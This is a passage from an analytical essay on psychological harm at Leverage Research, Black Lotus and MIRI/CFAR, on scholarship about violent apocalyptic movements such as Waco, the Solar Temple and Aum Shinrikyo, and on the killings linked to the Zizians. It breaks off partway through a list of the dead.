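By 2016 Leverage was warning recruits that its techniques seemed to cause shaking, severe depression, paranoia and nightmares. A physicist who moved into its building in Oakland the next year heard screaming and hysterical crying through the walls. Colleagues told him this was normal. He had come to join a startup incubator, but it soon fell apart, and he began working full-time on the psychology program instead.

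Sessions at Leverage could last for hours. Brennan heard of a trainer who broke people down in six-hour "debugging" sessions, then could not sleep because her own sessions had given her panic attacks. Hardly any of the staff had professional training in psychology. One colleague could be a person's therapist, employer, housemate and lover. A therapist with any of those other ties to a client has an interest in what the client concludes.

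### A whole life in one building

Most staff lived in a four-story block or nearby, which seemed like a sensible way to save money. Leverage also handled many people's meals, transport and mail, and looked after them when a debugging session set off a crisis. Some foreign employees needed their jobs to keep their visas. According to Brennan, some people who left found they could no longer manage ordinary life on their own.

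Living there also meant that work had no clear end. In a comment on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a man who visited for a couple of months in 2014 remembered people working about 80 hours a week and treating this as proof that the productivity coaching worked. Alterman moved into the building that year, later joined the staff, and had a breakdown in 2018, during Leverage's worst period. In his essay, he attributes the breakdown to his ethics. His surroundings may have contributed too, since few of the people he saw each day would have thought his hours strange.

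Romantic relationships made it harder to separate the roles. Larissa Rowe, who later handled Leverage's communications, acknowledged in response to criticism that the organization had no policy on who could date whom, and that Anders had had three long-term, consensual relationships with women who worked for Leverage or its affiliates. In 2018, an employee he was seeing discovered that he had hidden another relationship with a colleague. Anders told Laurenson this was "the worst thing I've done". Many staff believed that his relationships affected who got money and support.

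Leverage gave four men, including Anders, the title of "master", and a former employee said that their status kept people from seeing problems with their character. When a woman filed a complaint of sexual abuse against one of them, an internal investigation concluded that he had shown bad judgment. He denies any wrongdoing.

Staff had also started keeping secrets from one another. In 2015 Anders told experienced staff to hide certain information from trainees living in the same building, and told the trainees to try to find it. He was worried about trainees learning confidential information, such as donor lists, and wanted to test how well the staff could guard it. Later, research groups also kept their work secret from each other. Brennan argues that this stopped the healthier groups from noticing what was going wrong in the others.

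Secrecy also affected people who hadn't chosen to join. About twenty people, mostly of student age, spent the summer of 2016 in Leverage's house for a program called the Pareto Fellowship. Some didn't know Leverage was involved until they arrived. One fellow wrote in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* that the program included psychological experimentation without informed consent. Another said most fellows had found the summer useful but also "weird and sketchy". Several later took jobs at Leverage.

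Outsiders' suspicion then made the isolation worse. At rationalist parties, Leverage staff had to defend their employer instead of making small talk, so they went to fewer parties. Shaved heads have much the same effect in Iannaccone's account, though in Leverage's case much of the stigma came from the wider community.

### Bodywork and demons

In 2015, a funder introduced some of the staff to an energy healer. They arrived skeptical but were soon weeping and shaking on the floor. Two years later, the same funder sent a teacher of "bodywork", a kind of therapeutic touch. One employee was sick for days after the teacher pressed on their chest. But bodywork seemed to reach parts of the mind that charting couldn't, and it impressed funders. In 2017, Anders had promised Thiel that within three years he would find or train ten "masters", people who excelled in their fields.

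By the summer of 2018, staff at Leverage were using "emergency" to describe colleagues who were screaming or convulsing and needed hours or days of help. On July 4, one of the leading practitioners, who wanted to slow down, called a meeting about safety. She brought a list of harms that included fever, bad headaches and being unable to bear other people's company, and her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. By her account, Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. He told Laurenson that he had thought the practitioner and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. The practitioner considered leaving but stayed because she expected things to get much worse and would not abandon her colleagues. Several others said they had also knowingly taken psychological risks because they cared about each other and wanted Leverage to survive.

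During sessions, people sometimes had vivid images that seemed to have wills of their own, or that others said they had seen too. Participants called these "intention objects", and some called them demons. Several groups decided the objects were contagious. One employee's group told him he was unknowingly passing them on and asked him to stop seeing a close friend. He refused and left the group.

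Nobody could prove that they weren't infected. When three women reported similar nightmares about being sexually harmed by a figure who resembled a colleague, others asked the colleague whether he was unconsciously causing the dreams. He didn't think so, but under the theory his answer proved nothing, because he might be causing them without knowing it. This is a clear case of what Lifton called "doctrine over person", although no leader had planned it.

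One skeptical employee proposed a test in which people who said they could read information from someone's body at a distance would stand behind a wall and say whether anyone was on the other side. Colleagues gave him examples instead, and he could always think of an ordinary way they might have got the information.

For several months in late 2018, groups accused one another of psychic attacks in what staff called the "Intention War". The sides followed old quarrels over status and lovers. Brennan reports that even deciding who would get the groceries meant working around people's beliefs about demons. On June 30, 2019, Anders told everyone at a meeting that the project had stopped fulfilling its function.

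### How many people Leverage harmed

Most outsiders learned about this in October 2021, when Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published an essay describing months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. She wrote that for months she had prayed for hours on most nights to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues, and she acknowledged that this was insane.

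Leverage held an inquiry, led by a board member of an affiliated company. According to LessWrong's *Leverage Research*, the inquiry contacted 45 current and former team members and interviewed 15. Almost all of them called their experience positive overall, though most also described very difficult periods. They disagreed with Curzi's picture of Leverage as a whole, but most thought she was honestly describing her own time there and that others had been through something similar. The inquiry estimated that three to five of about 43 people may have had very negative experiences.

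That estimate could easily be too low. Two-thirds of the people contacted gave no interview, and the people Leverage had hurt most had the least reason to trust an inquiry by its associates. Some who did take part later told Laurenson that the report had "whitewashed" what happened. Anders had also asked departing staff to sign an informal agreement not to speak badly of the organization. But some former staff thought that hostile critics had made it risky to say anything good. One wrote anonymously that the list of complaints circulating online contained false claims and did not match their experience, and another former employee agreed.

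People also disagree about whether anyone became psychotic. Curzi believed that at least one person had. Laurenson found the person she thought Curzi most likely meant, who denied it and said that everyone in the program talked strangely at the time. That person's manager said they had performed normally at work. Laurenson found little evidence of psychotic breaks. In the LessWrong discussion, though, people argued over a report that someone at Leverage had believed he was learning from Immanuel Kant "live across time". One commenter was not surprised that colleagues might miss such a sign, because an acquaintance had once said that God was talking to him through his cereal box, and a mutual friend took this for a metaphor. Such an illness would be even harder to spot in a group whose members already talk about demons and can't agree on whether they mean it literally.

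A tenth of a workplace being badly harmed is a lot, even if most people there enjoyed themselves. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that the difference is often whether people feel secure enough to push back or leave. An employee with savings and friends elsewhere could treat a session about demons as an odd evening, but someone without them couldn't easily refuse the next session.

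### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, drew on *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game about magicians, to teach members how to ignore social norms and take charge of their lives. He supposedly understood the system best, which gave him a great deal of control. Brennan calls him an alleged rapist and heard accounts of sexual boundary violations and of members being coerced into taking drugs. Brennan's article mentions no criminal charge.

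One former member thought that Dill's teaching about motives had harmed people more than any of this. Dill taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, men mostly to get sex and women mostly to get resources for their children. When an outsider did something kind, Dill would explain what they were really after. His followers therefore came to distrust the people who might have helped them, and the former member took a long time to learn to trust anyone again.

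Dill also used expected-value reasoning. He persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. By that reasoning, curing him justified any amount of their money, time or emotional effort. The calculation that values an hour of work at 125 lives has the same structure, but here Dill made the estimate and also received the benefits.

If a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader would ask several others what they thought. If three said he was wrong and the fourth took his side, he would send the fourth to talk to the objector, who would never hear about the other three. Even if each follower has only a one-in-four chance of taking his side, asking four will turn up at least one supporter about two times in three.

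The group also did some people good. One member had spent years in a dead-end job before Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days leading a team of a dozen, and he was good at it. Another member still cherishes what the camp was like when Dill wasn't there.

CFAR, which runs the reasoning workshops, had associated with Dill, and rationalists have argued about what its leaders knew. In the discussion of Curzi's essay, one person alleged that its leaders had noticed serious harm and tolerated it. A former staff member pointed to a public statement in which CFAR says its leaders did not know about the abuse and acted quickly once they learned of it. CFAR also admits serious failures there, including not finding out sooner.

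### Groups that had something else to do

Benton House, the early rationalist group house where Mike Blume got out of bed for the sake of the universe, had many of the same features. It recruited talented young people, some lonely or unemployed, and told them that the future depended on what they learned. Yet when Brennan asked former residents what they had done all day, they talked about learning to drive, getting a first programming job, helping someone immigrate and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

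One person from the troubled groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that you intended to let your comrades down. Another compared daily life to comforting a friend through a terrible breakup, except that it went on for years.

Leverage's Reserve team, which developed a cryptocurrency, had the same founder, building and theory of psychology as the rest of the organization, but Brennan's interviewees remembered teams with practical goals like this one as more functional. Reserve launched its product in 2019 and is still running. Even people inside Leverage thought the teams that did ten-hour debugging sessions were "cultier".

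Brennan concludes that a group is safer when its work can visibly fail. Programmers can see when their program crashes, but nobody can show that a conversation about someone's hidden motives has reached the wrong answer. A long session can also make a small quarrel feel important and impossible to settle. The comparison between groups within Leverage is the best evidence for Brennan's conclusion because so much else was the same, but it isn't an experiment. Steadier people may have chosen the practical teams. Leverage also moved struggling people from group to group rather than dismissing them, so the worst groups may have ended up with people who were already in trouble.

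Most of Brennan's interviewees also insisted that the beliefs themselves had done the damage. A common academic view is that beliefs in such groups are mostly excuses, and that the real control comes from isolation, lost sleep and threats. People who pride themselves on acting on ideas may be inclined to blame the beliefs. But at Leverage it is hard to separate the effects of the beliefs from those of the isolation. Nobody would have had a reason to ask a colleague to avoid his friend without a theory of contagious mental objects, and more people might have dismissed that theory if they had not been isolated.

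### MIRI and CFAR

A few days after Curzi's essay appeared, Jessica Taylor, who had been a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published her own account. She argued that most of what people found disturbing about Leverage had also happened in and around MIRI and CFAR.

Taylor had a psychotic episode in 2017. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and she lay still for days because she was afraid that moving would hurt the people around her. She connected this with her job at MIRI, where researchers had to take seriously the possibility that someone might cause a future AI to torture enormous numbers of people. They thought it unlikely, but bad enough to affect their decisions. Taylor considered it a natural extension of that work to imagine that she was creating hell.

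She also described how secrecy cut people off from one another. MIRI told researchers not to ask what their colleagues were working on, since even a refusal to answer might reveal that a secret project existed. When she wanted to write a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, someone discouraged her because open discussion could bring it sooner. MIRI's 2018 announcement that it would keep most new research private by default confirms part of her account. A laboratory can have good reasons for such a rule, but a frightened employee who thinks her worries are themselves dangerous information will find it hard to talk to anybody, including a therapist.

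Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known writers, replied that Taylor belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier, and that she had left out this important detail. By Alexander's account, Vassar taught that ordinary society is corrupt and traumatizing and that people must "jailbreak" themselves from it, sometimes with psychedelic drugs. Alexander thought this circle explained the cases of psychosis better than MIRI or CFAR did.

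Vassar disagreed, and Alexander added a correction after talking to him. They agreed that several related cases of psychosis had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community. Vassar had influenced some of the people involved, but he might not have been a central member of that group. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly introduced ideas that others spread, which Vassar also denied.

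Someone replying to Alexander pointed out that he was crediting Vassar with about as much power over other people's minds as Leverage's staff had credited to their mental objects. That is a fair warning against attributing every breakdown to the last person who talked to the victim. Still, if someone urged a fragile friend to take drugs and distrust everyone else, that could have done harm without any occult power.

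Both explanations could be true. A job that involves imagining hell could leave someone in need of reassurance, and a circle that regards ordinary people as corrupt would be a poor place to find it. Nobody can tell how much the job or the circle contributed, or whether Taylor would have become ill in some other job.

People who knew several of these organizations mostly rejected a direct comparison with Leverage. The man who had visited in 2014 rated how much each one distorted its members' sense of reality, giving Leverage about 9 and saying that neither MIRI nor CFAR would score above 7. Another person who had been close to the organizations saw a few related problems elsewhere but thought Leverage was much more extreme. These are impressions, and a 7 would still be some cause for concern.

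CFAR later held a meeting where current and former staff tried to talk openly about what had happened there, including anything they had been hiding. One participant found it healing. CFAR's former head of workshops had declined the invitation, unable to believe that attending would be safe.

### With and without a leader

Dill fits the popular picture of a cult leader. He claimed special insight, chose which opinions a doubter would hear, and gained from his followers' sacrifices. Lifton's and Lalich's accounts work well for a group like his because both give a large role to a leader who shapes what members experience.

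Leverage fits this pattern less well, because Brennan's interviewees were clear that no single person was to blame and that in the worst research groups everyone was both harming and being harmed. The people who asked a colleague to give up his friend believed they were protecting themselves from an infection. But the lack of a single wrongdoer doesn't mean everyone was equally responsible. Anders raised the money, made the promise about ten masters and rebuked the person who tried to slow the research down, and those decisions mattered whether or not he meant any harm.

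Unlike both, MIRI was an employer with a specialized subject and did not organize its researchers' whole lives. Taylor's account implies that secrecy and frightening subject matter can isolate a person even in such a workplace, while Alexander's places the danger in an informal circle that had no staff list, premises or director to handle complaints.

The size of the mission also mattered differently in the two cases. The content of Taylor's fears came from ideas about AI and astronomical suffering. At Leverage, the content came from a theory of psychology, and the mission mainly affected how much people would put up with. Brennan suggests that this happens often among people who believe that AI will soon decide everything but can't find a way to help. Someone who thinks that only depression or procrastination keeps them from preventing extinction will try almost anything to fix it, and will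 keep trying long after they would have quit an ordinary self-help course.

When one person causes the harm, the others can sometimes end it by expelling that person. Brennan thinks Black Lotus would have been fine without Dill. Leverage had no such person to expel, and its groups kept frightening each other until Anders disbanded the whole project.

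## What earlier apocalyptic movements show about violence

Most groups that expect the end of the world never hurt anyone. Bromley and Melton's *Violence and Religion in Perspective* lists six main cases of collective violence involving new religious movements in the second half of the twentieth century, from the Manson Family murders of 1969 to the Heaven's Gate suicides of 1997. It also lists a few groups that had moved toward violence. By comparison, the United States alone has over 2,000 religious groups.

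These figures don't give a rate, because several of the violent groups were not American and many of the 2,000 don't expect the world to end soon. But the belief is very common. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults, 39% said that humanity is living in the end times, which would be around 100 million people. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed Americans and Canadians and found that people differ in how soon they expect the end, whether they think God or humans will cause it, and whether they think it will be good. These surveys didn't measure violence, but if expecting the end were enough to make people violent, such violence would be obviously widespread.

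### Attacked, fragile and revolutionary groups

*How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) compares seven apocalyptic movements, most of which had been involved in killings or suicides. Wessinger, a historian of religion, asks what goal each group's members cared about most, their "ultimate concern", and whether they thought they were achieving it.

Wessinger calls a group "assaulted" if outsiders attack it because they think it is dangerous. A "fragile" group starts the violence itself, because internal problems and outside opposition have convinced its members that their goal is failing. A "revolutionary" movement has a doctrine that believers should overthrow the existing order by force. In *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024), Wessinger stresses that a group can move from one category to another as events unfold.

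Her example of a revolutionary group is the Montana Freemen, who wanted to replace the federal government with republics under biblical law. In 1996, they held out against the FBI for 81 days, and nobody died. The FBI took advice from scholars, including Wessinger, who urged it to keep the siege quiet and offer terms that let the Freemen continue their fight in court. She has an interest in thinking this advice worked, but the outcome contrasts sharply with that of an earlier siege in Texas.

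### The Branch Davidians

The Branch Davidians were an offshoot of Seventh-day Adventism who lived together outside Waco, Texas. Their leader, David Koresh, taught that he would die in the final war and return to set up God's kingdom. On February 28, 1993, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) tried to force their way into the group's building by surprise. They had warrants to arrest Koresh and search for illegal machine guns. Four agents and six Davidians died in the shooting that day.

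The FBI took over, and in the first 24 days its negotiators got 21 children and 14 adults out. But each time adults left, the FBI's tactical team punished those who remained, for instance by cutting off the electricity, playing loud noise and damaging their cars with tanks. The Davidians already believed the forces of "Babylon" would attack God's people, so this treatment made Koresh look like a true prophet.

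On April 14, Koresh promised to come out once he had written down his interpretation of the Seven Seals in the Book of Revelation. On April 19, before he had finished, the FBI used tanks to put tear gas into the building. About six hours later, fires broke out in at least three places. Wessinger counts 76 dead, including 22 children aged 13 or under. Nine people escaped, and one of them carried out a disk with Koresh's interpretation of the First Seal. Wessinger takes the disk as evidence that Koresh meant to keep his promise, though it shows only that he had started writing.

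John Danforth, a former senator whom the government appointed to investigate, concluded in 2000 that Davidians had lit the fires. Wessinger thinks this is possible, and that Koresh and his closest followers may have decided in the last eighteen minutes to bring about the deaths he had predicted, which would have turned an assaulted group into a fragile one. The word "assaulted" describes who started the violence and doesn't mean the group was harmless. Koresh had committed statutory rape against girls he called his wives.

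### The Solar Temple

Joseph Di Mambro and Luc Jouret led the Order of the Solar Temple, which had members in Switzerland, France and Canada. They expected an ecological catastrophe, after which a chosen few would begin a better age. Walliss recounts in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence* that the group set up farms in Canada where it hoped to survive.

Jouret had been a popular lecturer on New Age subjects, and his talks brought in many of the members and much of the money. In the early 1990s, a Canadian court convicted him of trying to buy a gun with a silencer. He got only a $1,000 fine and a year's probation, but invitations to speak stopped, and police wiretaps recorded him saying he was tired and eager to leave the world.

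At the rituals of Di Mambro's group, spiritual "masters" and King Arthur's sword seemed to appear out of the dark. In 1990, his son discovered that these were tricks done with lights and props, and began telling people. Antonio Dutoit, the member who had run the effects, confirmed it and left the group. Other members asked for their money back. Di Mambro was also seriously ill with cancer and diabetes.

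As the plan to survive on earth failed, the leaders talked more about leaving earth. They taught that members could make a "transit" to the star Sirius by dying. In October 1994, 53 members and former members died in Quebec and Switzerland. Some killed themselves and others were murdered, including Dutoit and his family. Another 16 people died in 1995 and five more in 1997.

The Solar Temple's members had always believed in both survival on earth and escape from the body. The leaders' troubles seem to have determined which idea prevailed, so someone who had read the group's teachings in 1986 would have had little reason to predict the deaths.

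### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement led by Shoko Asahara, began with a plan to save everyone. Asahara predicted a nuclear war around 1999 but said that spiritual effort could prevent it. Aum would have to train 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns by 1993 and open a center in every country. The number of people who had renounced ordinary life to join grew quickly, from three in 1986 to 113 in 1988, but by 1990 Aum still had less than 2% of the people it needed.

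Asahara and 24 other members ran for parliament that year. He predicted he would top the poll, but got 1,783 votes out of about 500,000. Afterwards he announced that Aum would save only its own members, and the group secretly began developing biological and chemical weapons.

Aum members had already killed by then. One follower had died during harsh religious exercises, and members murdered another who wanted to leave. In November 1989, they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara sold his blood as a sacred drink and claimed that university tests had found unique DNA in it, but Sakamoto had discovered that there were no such tests. Each crime made any later investigation more dangerous to the group. On March 20, 1995, when Aum's leaders expected a police raid, members released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo subway trains. At least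 twelve people died and more than 5,000 were injured.

Robert Jay Lifton, whose eight features of thought reform appeared earlier, interviewed former Aum members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). He was struck by how many of the group's inner circle were highly educated. One of the five men who released the gas was a heart surgeon, and others had studied physics at leading universities. Lifton found that recruits had wanted intense spiritual experiences that their careers did not offer. Aum presented its mysticism as a kind of science, so scientific training did not make them suspicious of it. But most of Aum's roughly 10,000 Japanese followers knew nothing about the weapons. The scientists' education better explains Aum's ability to make nerve gas than its reasons for making it.

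Lifton's account of how Aum justified killing is more useful here. In Tibetan Buddhism, *phowa* is a practice for guiding a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth. Asahara called it *poa* and applied it to murder. He taught that some people would accumulate bad karma if they went on living, so an enlightened guru who had them killed was helping them. Usually, the strongest reason not to kill someone is the harm to that person. A compassionate follower who believed this doctrine no longer had that reason and could rely only on his trust in Asahara's judgment.

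Wessinger classes Aum as fragile rather than revolutionary, because its killings were meant to silence critics, stop people from leaving and hold off the police. Its doctrine did look forward to a final war, which its weapons might have started, and she thinks it might have become fully revolutionary if the police had not caught its leaders.

Aum's early plan was an example of what Wessinger calls "avertive apocalypticism", the belief that a coming disaster can still be prevented. Most people who worry about extinction from AI hold a secular form of this belief. Religious groups that hold it are usually peaceful, and some respond by reciting the rosary. Aum was unusual because it set itself an unreachable target and a deadline, and its leader could not admit a mistake.

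### Do opponents cause the violence?

The sociologist John R. Hall puts more of the blame on the conflict between a group and its opponents. Typically, former members and worried relatives complain, reporters take up the story, and officials investigate. The group sees this as persecution and becomes more hostile, which convinces its opponents that they were right. In *Apocalypse Observed* (2000), Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh argue that society's response helps produce the violence, along with the group's beliefs and leader.

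In Hall's best case, Waco, the fear of a second Jonestown helped bring about a similar disaster. More than 900 followers of Jim Jones had died at Jonestown in Guyana in 1978, after a congressman's unwelcome visit. According to Bromley and Melton, Hall traces how Koresh's opponents warned of another mass suicide, and how this fear influenced the ATF's decision to go in by surprise.

Walliss accepts this explanation for Waco but thinks that opposition is neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. His strongest counterexample is Heaven's Gate, whose members believed that a spaceship would take them to a higher "Next Level". At first they expected to board it alive. After one of their two leaders, Bonnie Lu Nettles, died of cancer in 1985, the other, Marshall Applewhite, taught that the body was only a "vehicle" that the soul could leave behind. He also taught that nobody could reach the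 Next Level without him. In the 1990s, he came to believe, wrongly, that he too had cancer. By his teaching, his followers would be stranded on earth if he died first. In March 1997, he and 38 followers killed themselves.

Police were not surrounding the Heaven's Gate members when they died. Wessinger points out that the group was very sensitive to ridicule and that hostile press coverage had hurt Applewhite in the 1970s, but that was twenty years before the deaths. Walliss is more convincing, because the group's doctrine and Applewhite's mistaken belief that he was ill are enough to explain why they died when they did.

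Hall's argument is also easy to misuse as a reason not to investigate such groups. Aum's opponents were right about it, and Sakamoto was investigating a real fraud. If critics had left Aum alone, families would have had nobody to help them. Waco is better evidence against surprise raids and punishments that make a leader look like a prophet than against investigation.

### When the date passes

For decades, most people who discussed failed predictions had in mind the story told in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. That story was not one of violence, though a failed prediction sounds like an obvious trigger for it.

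Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed she received messages from outer space. She said a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists expected believers who had given up a lot for the prediction, and who had each other's support, to keep believing after it failed. These believers would try to convert other people, because every new believer would make the belief easier to keep. To test this, the psychologists and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe.

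According to the book, that is what happened. The group had avoided publicity, but when no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group's "light" had persuaded God to call off the flood. Members then rang the newspapers themselves. A year later, Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

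*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' own notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. Long before the flood was due, Martin's chief supporter, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that none of them printed the announcements, but a magazine did. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book treats this as part of a period with little preaching, yet it treats a similar conversation with a visiting sergeant on December 18, after the first saucers had failed to come, as evidence of a new eagerness to convert people.

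The notes also show how much the researchers interfered. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Outside, he told Laughead that he was losing his faith, and Laughead gave an emotional speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the light. Another observer, Liz Williams, pretended to receive messages from space.

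The group broke up within weeks. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. She went on teaching for decades, but she never defended the prediction in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Kelly shows that the book is not good evidence that believers suddenly preach more after a prophecy fails, but he goes too far in writing that belief simply died. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. By May 1955, the Laugheads were waiting for another saucer. People seem able to give up a predicted date while keeping the worldview that led them to it.

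Dissonance theory doesn't depend on Martin's group either. Psychologists have tested it in many experiments, though those have problems too. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories had repeated a classic one. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved toward the essay's view. But the theory predicts a bigger change in people who felt free to refuse, and the laboratories did not find that difference.

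The book influenced rationalists too. A commenter on LessWrong's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted that Yudkowsky had relied on it in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". He argued that doubters leave first after a setback, so those who stay are more extreme on average even if nobody has changed their mind. This could still be true of other groups, and would fit the Solar Temple, where many people left before the deaths.

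Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that most groups in the published case studies collapsed after a failed prediction. Scholars had thought that groups generally survive, partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study. Groups that based their predictions on the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

Apocalyptic movements rarely collapse violently, with one exception, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God in Uganda. It predicted that the world would end in 1992, in 1995 and on the last day of 1999. After the third prediction failed, members began asking for their donations back. About 780 people died in the spring of 2000, many of them murdered. The evidence is patchy, but Walliss thinks the leaders killed those who complained and then arranged the deaths of the rest. If so, the danger came from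 leaders who could neither repay their followers nor explain the failed predictions.

### Why people will kill or die for a cause

Studies of whole groups can't explain why one member takes part in violence and another doesn't. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that people turn to violence when three conditions are met. They want to matter, often after a humiliation or failure. They find a story in which violence is the way to matter. And they have friends who believe the story and admire those who act on it.

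The best evidence comes from people who had already become extremists. Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski (2017) compared violent and nonviolent extremists in a sample of 1,496 people in the United States with extreme political or religious views. The violent ones were more likely to have failed at work or in relationships and to have radical friends. This supports the theory, but the researchers relied on public records, mostly press and court reports, and reporters look harder for a troubled past when somebody has killed people.

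Aum's scientists fit the theory only partly. They had good careers and had not obviously failed at anything, though they may have felt that their lives lacked meaning. If that feeling counts, almost any recruit would fit, which makes the theory hard to test.

Other psychologists study "sacred values", things that a person refuses to trade for money or comfort. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about imaginary peace deals. Those who regarded the land or the right of return as sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence when a deal added money, and less so when the other side instead gave up something it held sacred. The FBI's offer to the Freemen may similarly have worked because it did not ask them to sell their cause.

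In a later experiment, Clara Pretus and colleagues studied 38 young Muslim men in Barcelona who were open to extremist ideas. After other players in a computer game stopped throwing them the ball, some of the men said they were more willing to fight and die for values they had not previously regarded as sacred. The sample is tiny, and people who say they would fight may not do so, but the finding fits the case studies, in which groups often became more dangerous as they became more isolated.

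Astronomical stakes could work like a sacred value, even though expected-value reasoning allows anything to be traded for enough of something else. If a goal is worth 10¹⁶ lives, nobody could offer enough in exchange for it. Someone who takes that number literally may therefore refuse every compromise, just as the settlers refused the money. Nobody has tested whether people who believe in such stakes behave this way.

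### What predicts violence

Comparisons of cases best support a few warning signs. One is a belief that the faithful must bring about the end themselves. Wessinger considers this a key question, and people who expect God to do everything have less reason to attack anyone. Another is a leader whom nobody can contradict and whose authority is weakening through illness, exposure or failure. A third is a group that stops trying to save outsiders, as Aum did after the election. Wessinger is most worried when members feel persecuted and believe their goal is failing. She thinks the Davidians endured weeks of pressure because it seemed to prove them right. Earlier crimes also matter because they give leaders something to hide.

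Most of these signs are changes in a group rather than permanent features. A charismatic leader, communal living and strange beliefs are common in groups that never harm anyone, so they are poor warnings by themselves. Even the better signs come from a few disasters that scholars studied knowing how they ended. Researchers have much less often studied groups that had the same problems but remained peaceful. Wessinger included one, Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group that moved to Garland, Texas, to meet God in 1998. It shared several features with the violent groups, but nobody was hurt when God did not appear.

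Because violence is rare, even an excellent checklist would flag mostly peaceful groups. Suppose that one apocalyptic group in 500 will turn violent, and that a checklist flags 90% of those groups but also 10% of the rest. Among 5,000 groups, it would flag nine of the ten violent ones and 499 peaceful ones, so more than 98% of the flagged groups would be peaceful. If the police then treated all 508 as the ATF treated the Davidians, some of the peaceful groups might become violent.

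## The Zizians: a theory of never yielding, and six deaths

Several small groups from the rationalist community made their members miserable, but prosecutors have charged people from only one of them with murder. Police and journalists call its members the Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the leader. LaSota's lawyers say she avoids the term and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Member of cultlike Zizians group charged in the killings of her parents* (2026). The group kept no membership list, so reporters or police officers usually judge who is a Zizian.

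### From reasoning workshops to box trucks

LaSota trained as an engineer in Alaska and moved to the Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help prevent a disaster caused by AI. She attended workshops at CFAR, lived for a while on boats with friends to avoid rent, and wrote a long blog about morality and the mind.

By 2019 she had turned against both CFAR and MIRI. She accused them of mistreating transgender women like herself, and said MIRI had paid off a former employee who was making damaging claims about it. She saw this as giving in to blackmail, which she thought MIRI's own researchers had shown one should never do.

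That November, LaSota and three others went to a campground in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding a reunion. They wore robes and masks and blocked the entrance with vehicles. Children on an unrelated trip were staying at the site. Armed police arrested all four protesters, who later sued over their treatment in custody. One was Alexander Leatham, a promising mathematics student. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) reports that her life began to unravel with that arrest.

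Members of the group later lived in trucks on land in Vallejo owned by Curtis Lind, who was nearly 80. They stopped paying rent, and he went to court to evict them. In August 2022, somebody reported that LaSota had fallen from a boat in San Francisco Bay, and her family published an obituary. The authorities now allege that she faked her death to escape the charges from the protest, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

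### The deaths

In November 2022, shortly before the eviction, several tenants allegedly attacked Lind with knives and a samurai sword. The sword went through his body, and he lost an eye. Courthouse News reports that Lind drew a gun, killed tenant Emma Borhanian, and wounded Leatham. He survived because a neighbor helped him.

On New Year's Eve that year, someone killed Richard and Rita Zajko at home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, shooting them both in the head. Their only child, Michelle, turned 30 that day. She had done research in bioinformatics, met members of the group while interning at NASA, and moved to Vermont.

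The next killing came two years later, on January 17, 2025, when someone stabbed Lind to death outside his property in Vallejo. He was due to testify about the 2022 attack. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist who had studied at Oxford, of "lying in wait" for Lind to stop him from testifying, according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025).

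Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland pulled over a car on a highway in northern Vermont. Teresa Youngblut, a 21-year-old computer science student, was driving. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire and killed Maland, and that another agent then wounded her and killed her passenger, Felix Bauckholt, whom friends knew as Ophelia. Youngblut and Snyder had applied for a marriage license two months earlier, according to public records found by Open Vallejo and reported in *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025).

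The six dead, in order, are:

- Emma Borhanian, a member of the group. Lind shot her while, prosecutors say, she and others were attacking him.
- Rita Zajko, 69, the mother of a member.
- Richard Zajko, 72, the father of the same member.
- Curtis Lind, 82, the group's former landlord and a witness against two of its members.
- David Maland, 44, a Border Patrol agent.
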